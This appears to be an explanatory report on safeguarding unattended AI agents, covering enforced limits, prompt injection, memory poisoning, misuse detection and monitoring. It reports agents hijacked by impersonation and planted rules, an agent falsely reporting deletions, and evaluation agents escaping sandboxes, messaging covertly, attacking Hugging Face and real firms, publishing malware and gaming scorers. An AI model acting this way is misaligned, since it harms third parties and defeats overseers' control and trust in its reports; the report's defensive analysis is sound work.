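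In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat AI models like employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious. He says the controls on what a model can access and do must therefore "sit outside the model". He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. He also wants an emergency brake, and says an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, notes Nadella's view that a model provider's assurances don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility.

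The emergency brake is the least useful of Nadella's proposals when an agent runs overnight, because it lets an authorised person stop a run but doesn't ensure that anyone is watching. His other demand, that companies assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start, would have protected PocketOS better. An agent contained in the staging environment would have had no key to the live database, so nobody would have needed to react within nine seconds.

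### What enforced limits cost

Crane concludes from his own case that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person. This requirement would have saved his database. But for an agent that legitimately deletes old test volumes every night, it would bring back the problems of permission prompts, where jobs stall and people approve requests without reading them.

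Narrow credentials have a different drawback, which is that somebody has to predict what the agent will need, and the work stops if they leave something out. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't tidy it up even after the owner has approved its suggestions. The owner can grant permission to delete for that one step, but it is easier to grant full access permanently. PocketOS's token had more power than its purpose required for much the same reason, which Abdelwahab admits was "the path of least resistance."

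Prompt rules also cover matters that software can't easily check. No permission system can enforce "don't change more of the code than you need to" or "be patient with elderly guests". It makes sense to keep such rules in the prompt, because a lapse is usually tolerable, and to use enforced limits for actions that nobody can reverse.

A delay before permanent deletion is among the least disruptive enforced limits, because the agent can finish its work without waiting for anyone. It still causes some confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a later thread on Railway's forum, meirelon reported that deletions had no effect although the software confirmed them. The deletions had worked, but the volumes stayed visible during the 48-hour window, and the user had kept repeating the commands. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the volumes.

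The delay also helps only if someone opens the link that Railway emails for restoring the volume within two days. If the volume held a live database, customers will complain well before then. But if an agent deletes an archive on the Friday evening of a long weekend, the two days end on Sunday evening, and the email is still unread when the office opens on Tuesday.

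## Messages from people who are not the user

A standing instruction protects the hotel owner only if the agent gives it more weight than text from other people. This rarely came up in chat because, apart from the system prompt, nearly everything the model read came from the user. Designers could therefore assume that whoever wrote a message had the right to give instructions.

That assumption fails for an agent, which reads a lot that its user did not write. The hotel's agent may read guests' emails, reviews on a travel site, a supplier's invoice, its own notes from last week and messages from another company's booking agent. Any of these can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction.

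### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In jailbreaking, the user tries to talk a model out of its rules. In prompt injection, someone else writes text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and the user is usually the victim. Refusal training is better suited to preventing jailbreaking, because some requests are harmful whoever makes them. But a model can't judge a request to forward an invoice without knowing who made it, since forwarding the invoice is harmless if the user asked and a breach of confidence if a stranger did.

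Legitimate companies can also send prompts to other people's agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had used the prompts as an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A customer who trusts Alibaba Cloud to host a website might not want it to direct their agent.

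Someone who pastes an email into a chatbot has had the chance to read it and sees the reply. In an unattended run, the harness adds the email to the model's input, and nobody is there to notice an odd sentence in it.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 41 scenarios. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually do worse, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool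 call they needed. However, the participants had only one turn, so the rates leave out attacks that build up over several messages.

### Why labels do not settle who is speaking

The harness labels each part of the text the model reads as the system prompt, a user's message, a tool result or the model's own output. Developers train models to use tool results as information and never follow instructions in them. But the labels and the content reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to act according to the labels.

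In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a passage determined how the model represented it, and the label made almost no difference. They put identical passages of web text under five different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal numbers. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, it gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when every passage was labelled as the user's.

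An outsider can choose a message's style but not its labels. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks similar to those in their training, which leaves them exposed to new ones. A probe needs access to a model's internals, so the result may not hold for the leading closed models.

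### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues give the most detailed account of what agents do for people who don't own them. In February 2026 they set up six agents in OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, lasting memory and access to the group chat service Discord. The agents could run shell commands without restriction and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

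Each agent had an owner with administrative control. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, mostly by talking to them.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira listed directories, transferred files and ran commands without their owner's involvement. A researcher who claimed to be short of time got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, it supplied the number along with bank details. (The team had invented the details for the test.)

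These attacks were deliberate, but a colleague who asked for the wrong mailbox by mistake would probably have received the same list. The agents had no working check on who was entitled to ask, so by the test for silent failure, the safeguard had failed before anyone exploited it.

Ash also reported deletions that had not happened. One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, told it a fictional password by email, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner, Chris, then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. He also had to reinstall the email program.

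In another case, a researcher objected that Ash had published names without consent. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the text of the current session. Another researcher discovered this when Ash acknowledged knowing the person it had supposedly forgotten. The complaints went on for over an hour, and Ash agreed to leave the server. Chris then told Ash it could stay, and it complied at once. If he had been asleep, nobody with the authority to end the dispute would have been there.

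A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash by changing their Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID did not match and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. On the researcher's instructions, it then deleted its memory and configuration files, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

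A slower attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher later added new rules to the document. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but complied in every case once the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the server, tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and shared the link with another agent without being asked.

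In one of the remaining cases, two agents kept each other talking for about an hour. In another, ten emails with large attachments disabled an email server. In a third, Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an unexplained error from its model provider. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email a defamatory accusation to its contacts.

Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of messages with fake marks of authority, and Ash refused to forge an email's sender. Someone emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents correctly dismissed the email, but they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true.

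Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures exist, not to measure how often they occur. They gave the agents unusually broad powers and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, so the study is better evidence about whose instructions agents follow than about how agents behave in long unattended runs.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

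Newer models are harder to hijack, at least with obvious attacks. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6. The agents Doug and Mira used the same model and harness, but they ran commands for non-owners. The challenge agent had explicit rules against obeying emails, which may explain part of the difference. A stranger's request for a secret is also easier to recognise as an attack than a request to move a file.

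Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, evaluated agents on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. It ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
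| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto-review was associated with about 70% fewer successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, with 42 of 720 attempts succeeding (5.83%) compared with 137 of 720 (19.03%) without it. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode's classifier, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The zero success rate with auto mode is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that the classifier stops them.

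Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the results, so none of the tested models had an obvious advantage. But Trajectory Labs did not tune the attacks to the models under test, and a determined attacker would. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out any protections in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the evaluation, and that version might score differently.

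None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they were not independent. If they had been, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

Willison welcomed the figures but asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, though it exploits the agent's computing environment rather than planted instructions.

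### Text that stays in memory

If an agent saves an injected instruction to memory, the instruction can outlast the message that carried it. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single email can leave a memory entry that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject. By then the user may have deleted the email. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent reading its instruction files has no way to tell an entry the user wrote from one an add-on inserted.

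In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a simulated agent that decided welfare claims using a simple rule about income and household size. After ten of 40 claims, they added one fake policy note to its memory, with an instruction to deny low-income applicants from one region. From then on, the agent denied every eligible applicant the note targeted. The region's wrongful denial rate rose to 88.9% with the small model Qwen-2.5 3B. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o also followed the note in every targeted case.

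They repeated the test with a more complicated rule that had five conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%, but wrongful denials in the region rose from 25% to 87.5%. A manager who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, overall accuracy fell from 100% to 92.5%, which is easier to notice, and wrongful denials in the region rose from zero to 75%.

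Hossain and colleagues put the note into memory themselves, so their experiment shows what a stored falsehood can do but doesn't test how easily a stranger could store one. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested this by hiding instructions in otherwise harmless outside material. On average, the instructions reached memory in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. A warning in the prompt substantially reduced these rates but gave little protection once an instruction was in memory.

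There is much less evidence from real use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates attacks shown in experiments from those confirmed in the wild. It lists no destructive outbreak in a live memory service, but it does list real malware that changed coding agents' configuration so that the malware's code would keep running.

OpenAI has confirmed a related case from its own training runs, in an account that Willison quotes. A model that was updating software summarised its work during context compaction, then added instructions that nobody had given it, including a statement that it did not "answer to corporations or governments". The model resumed the task without mentioning the instructions, and they did not appear in a later summary. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour and described such cases as extremely rare. No outsider was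 involved, so checking who sends messages to an agent would not have prevented this.

### Filtering, limiting and checking identity

Filters try to catch planted text before it does harm. Anthropic screens web pages, files and tool results, and adds a warning to the model's text if something looks like an injection. This adds little overhead and doesn't interrupt the work, but it helps only if the model acts on the warning. Hossain and colleagues' filter checked entries before they reached memory and rejected the fake note in the simple test, but with the five-condition rule and GPT-4o-mini, 16.7% of the targeted decisions still went wrong. The filter matches fixed word patterns, and its designers acknowledge that rewording can defeat it.

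Planted text can also cause harm without containing an instruction. Wei and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 was better at catching planted commands than planted false information. For example, an email that gives the hotel the wrong bank details for a supplier contains no instruction, but the next payment may go to a thief.

Limiting what an agent can reach works even when an attacker tricks the model. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, an attacker can't use planted text to steal the data. Claude's web tool applied this idea by refusing to open addresses that the model had built from private data on an attacker's instructions. The researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by tightening the rule, without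 having to train the model to recognise the trick.

Limits on what an agent can do protect only against the actions they block. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with restricted network and file access. Attacks succeeded in 45.8% of cases, compared with 40% in ordinary OpenClaw. One likely reason the restrictions didn't help is that many attacks misused actions the agent was allowed to take, such as putting a false value in a draft email.

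The garden-centre chain could have one agent read job applications and return only a score, while a separate program sends the emails. An instruction hidden in a CV might still raise that applicant's score, but it couldn't make the agent email the other applications to a stranger. The hotel has a harder problem because its agent must read guests' messages and change bookings in response. Its harness could let the agent open only the booking of the guest who wrote.

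That arrangement depends on verifying the guest's identity. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so the agent can check it in every channel. It would be safer for the harness to check the ID and decide which tools the sender may use before the model receives the message. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) recommends recording where each memory entry came from, which would let the harness treat a stranger's claim differently from the owner's instruction.

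Even a verified sender can pass on planted text, for example by forwarding a document without reading the paragraph that hijacks the agent. In Wei and colleagues' trials, attacks in emails from trusted senders succeeded 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% for web pages. Identity checks therefore work best alongside limits on what the agent can do with a forwarded document.

The hotel owner can test the identity check by messaging the agent in a new channel, from a second account with the same display name, and asking for the guest list. The log should show that the harness blocked the request. A refusal from the model alone is less reassuring, because Ash also refused until the researcher opened another channel.

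## Misuse detection that looks for a bad user

The hotel's harness can check who is writing to its agent. The model's developer also runs checks, but on the hotel, as one of many customers who might use the model to do harm.

### From a flag to a ban

Developers use classifiers to label what customers send and what the model returns. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models have some requests blocked as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware or extract data in bulk. Many other tasks are common to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals continue that work.

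A flag can also lead to a review of the account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes this process for business customers of its newest models. Automated systems screen the conversations first. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a flagged conversation, and a log they can't alter records each access. If the customer has broken the usage policy, the penalties range from a warning to a ban.

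Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. About 80% had misused Claude Code, so most were already working through an agent.

This kind of misuse detection assumes that harm is visible in a single exchange and that the person behind it has bad intent. Both are usually true in chat. Someone who asks a chatbot for ransomware reveals the harm and the intent in one sentence, and a ban ends that person's access to the model.

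### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

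Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The model received the work in pieces that each looked harmless. The operators also lied about who they were, so the intent behind the requests looked acceptable too. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

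In this case the first assumption failed, because the harm became visible only across many exchanges. The second held, since there were people with bad intent and Anthropic could ban their accounts, but by then some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders recognise the same attackers, and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and reports wider doubt about how autonomous the attacks were. But others said the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

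Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and argued that the way the group connected them to a model was new. It also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. That admission weakens the charge that the report was an advertisement. The complaint about missing indicators is more serious, because indicators could have helped outsiders confirm the intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, does include indicators for a later Russian espionage operation.

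Even with indicators, the 80% to 90% estimate would depend on Anthropic's own records of requests and their timing. The exact share makes little difference to the case against single-request checks, which could have missed the pattern even if people had done half the work.

### When the user did nothing wrong

After the agent deleted PocketOS's live database, a reviewer checking the company's account for bad intent would have found only a routine job in the user's messages. A ban would have punished the company that had just lost its data and left the same model running for everyone else.

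Cutting off access can stop an agent partway through a run, because the harness can no longer get tool calls from the model. This helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

Guru and colleagues describe how a risk score can miss harm that nobody intended. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce working attack software. The user's intent is effectively zero, so the formula would put the risk at zero even though the software is dangerous.

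Guru and colleagues' own score runs from 0 to 100 and adds three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. If an invented accident scored 0, 30 and 20 on these parts, adding them would give 50, whereas multiplying them would give 0 and hide the accident. But they applied the score only to accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so their results don't show how well it picks out accidents among ordinary customers. Anthropic would also still have to decide what to do about a high-scoring customer who meant no harm.

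The table separates what the user intended from what the agent did, and shows which safeguards can help in each case.

| | Agent keeps to its task | Agent exceeds its task |
|---|---|---|
| User means no harm | Ordinary work, such as repairing a booking form. No safeguard needs to act, though a misuse classifier may block the work by mistake | The PocketOS deletion. Permission prompts, the classifiers that replace them, standing instructions and enforced limits can help. A ban doesn't address the cause |
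| User means harm | The espionage campaign. Refusals, misuse classifiers, account reviews and bans can help | An attacker's agent destroys data that the attacker only wanted to copy. Refusals, misuse classifiers and bans can help. The attacker controls the harness, so its prompts and limits protect nobody else |

Usage terms apply in all four cells, but they mostly determine who is to blame. Prompt injection belongs in the top-right cell because the user is innocent and the stranger who planted the text may have no account to ban. Sender checks and limits on what the agent can access and do are the safeguards for that case.

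Stolen credentials are harder to classify because the account belongs to an innocent customer but the requests come from a thief. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer's past behaviour would look clean here too. The useful evidence is the change in behaviour, and according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for that change.

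### Looking across requests

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for patterns across many requests. Some still point to a bad user, such as someone who keeps rewording a blocked request or splits an attack across several accounts. Others concern the agent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

Guru and colleagues gave the group behind the espionage campaign the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 known attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. Anthropic has since changed what it looks for, and is developing signals for long sequences of autonomous steps and for attacks in which the model decides what to do next.

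Anthropic has difficulty joining API requests into sessions, which makes misuse harder to detect. Reading all of an account's requests together partly solves this, but a large business may have thousands of harmless runs in the same account, which make a harmful one harder to find.

There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Neither company appears to have published the share of harmful runs that its cross-request systems catch, or how often they raise false alarms. The 832 banned accounts are not enough to calculate the share caught, because they include only people Anthropic caught. The share of those accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

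Anthropic's September report found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. That is encouraging, but the report can count only the misuse Anthropic found. A better test would add staged attacks and staged accidents to real traffic and count how many the system flagged, much as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's classifier.

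Misuse detection can also be too slow. In the cases Anthropic describes, one group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. A review that begins the next morning can limit further attacks, but it's too late for the first victim. A classifier that blocks requests as they arrive is fast enough, but it may have only a single request to judge.

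### Customers whose data nobody keeps

Comparing today's request with last week's requires a record of last week's. Many businesses don't want the developer to keep one, and some hold medical records or client files that they have promised not to leave with outsiders. These businesses use zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they have the same weakness that the espionage group exploited.

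Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets stricter terms for the Fable and Mythos models released since June 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's general terms cover the other cases in the table.

| Data | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default, then deletion unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it |
| Anthropic, Fable models under a temporary exception | No retention, for eligible customers' internal business applications |
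| Anthropic, business chats that its classifiers flag as violations | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the classifier scores |
| OpenAI, ordinary API use | 30 days in its logs, unless the law requires longer |
| OpenAI, API use with zero data retention | Not kept after processing, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

Anthropic requires retention for these models because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but a temporary exception lets some customers use the Fable models without it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to those customers, and it can withdraw the exception if they misuse it. OpenAI says that zero retention requires approval and that the customer is responsible for making sure its own users follow the rules.

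Both companies have designed systems to end this trade-off. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The customer stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems analyse them there for patterns across requests. If they find one, they create an alert, called a "Safety Case", for the customer's security team to investigate. The alert contains no prompts or replies, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations.

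OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI each alert's category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

When an agent has exceeded its task, alerting the customer is a much better response than a ban. If an agent at a bank breaks into an internal database, OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity whether the bank had ordered a security test. If someone at the bank is awake to receive the alert, its security team can find out in a few minutes and revoke the agent's access if nobody ordered a test. Pogorelec lists this kind of unauthorised access among the things Anthropic's system can help identify, but gives no figures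 on how often the system succeeds.

The same arrangement is weaker against a malicious customer, who receives the detailed alert while the developer's staff can't read the evidence. It may also make linked accounts harder to recognise. If a thief splits an attack across keys stolen from three companies, each company's storage holds records of only a third of it.

Even under an ordinary retention policy, a detector can check only as far back as the stored records go. Suppose the hotel's agent sends a guest's passport scan to the wrong supplier every five weeks, in an email that the classifier rates as normal. If the developer keeps records for 30 days, it never has two of those emails to compare.

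## Monitoring that finds out too late

Recording an agent's run is only the first of four steps in monitoring it. A person or program must then read the record, an alert must reach someone who can act on it, and that person or a program must intervene. In chat, the user does all four almost without noticing.

In an unattended run, monitoring can record or detect a problem without stopping it. Suppose the hotel's agent starts changing the wrong bookings at 2 a.m. The harness saves the transcript, but nobody opens it until a guest complains. A program that reads transcripts could email the owner at 2:01, but the owner is asleep and the agent keeps running. Monitoring prevents harm that night only if the program can pause the run or call someone who will answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the purpose of monitoring as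 detecting a problem and then triggering automated safeguards or human review.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. All three had recorded the runs, but they took very different lengths of time to find out what the agents had done.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But they could all reach one internal server, which supplied software packages, and they found ways to exchange messages and get online through it.

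OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes signs of this from the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package server because it couldn't download a file its task required. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

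On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

By then, three of the four steps had worked. People had received the alert and identified its source, but they decided not to intervene. The network scan may have seemed harmless because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, though a scan like it would be alarming in an accounts department.

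The agents continued until the server failed under the load late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an administrator account that agents had created and to other evidence that agents controlled the server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

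Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

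Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 workers in the live system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

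Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, about a separate attack in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The agents were still extending their control nearly five hours later. Early on 20 July, responders removed the administrator accounts the agents had created. The responders also found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

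The Decoder reported in the summer that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. Going by OpenAI's later account, the company made the connection nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after an internal team first saw the message board.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had focused them on its employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as training and testing. There, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the test's scorer, which the monitors could have flagged. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

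### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had got online during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six of them. The earliest dated from April.

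In each test, the agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text from the computers of a fictional company. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded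 that the target was real and stopped.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of this, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach. PyPI's automated security systems had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own review.

The July search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. This brought the total to seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

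The transcript of the January run existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic recognised what it contained. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling can reveal a common fault but easily misses a rare one. Suppose, for illustration, that each transcript has a 1% chance of being picked for review. The chance of picking at least one of the six bad runs is then 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the problem in a record of many hours of work.

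### AISI's ten runs

AISI detected its incident much sooner. It was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to break into, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

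The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the full set of runs using automated scans and expert readers.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

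AISI responded quickly, but its one-hour response time is counted from the alert, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The first alert also depended on an agent using Tor. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, the network monitoring might not have flagged them. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

### From first signal to recognition

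| Event | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
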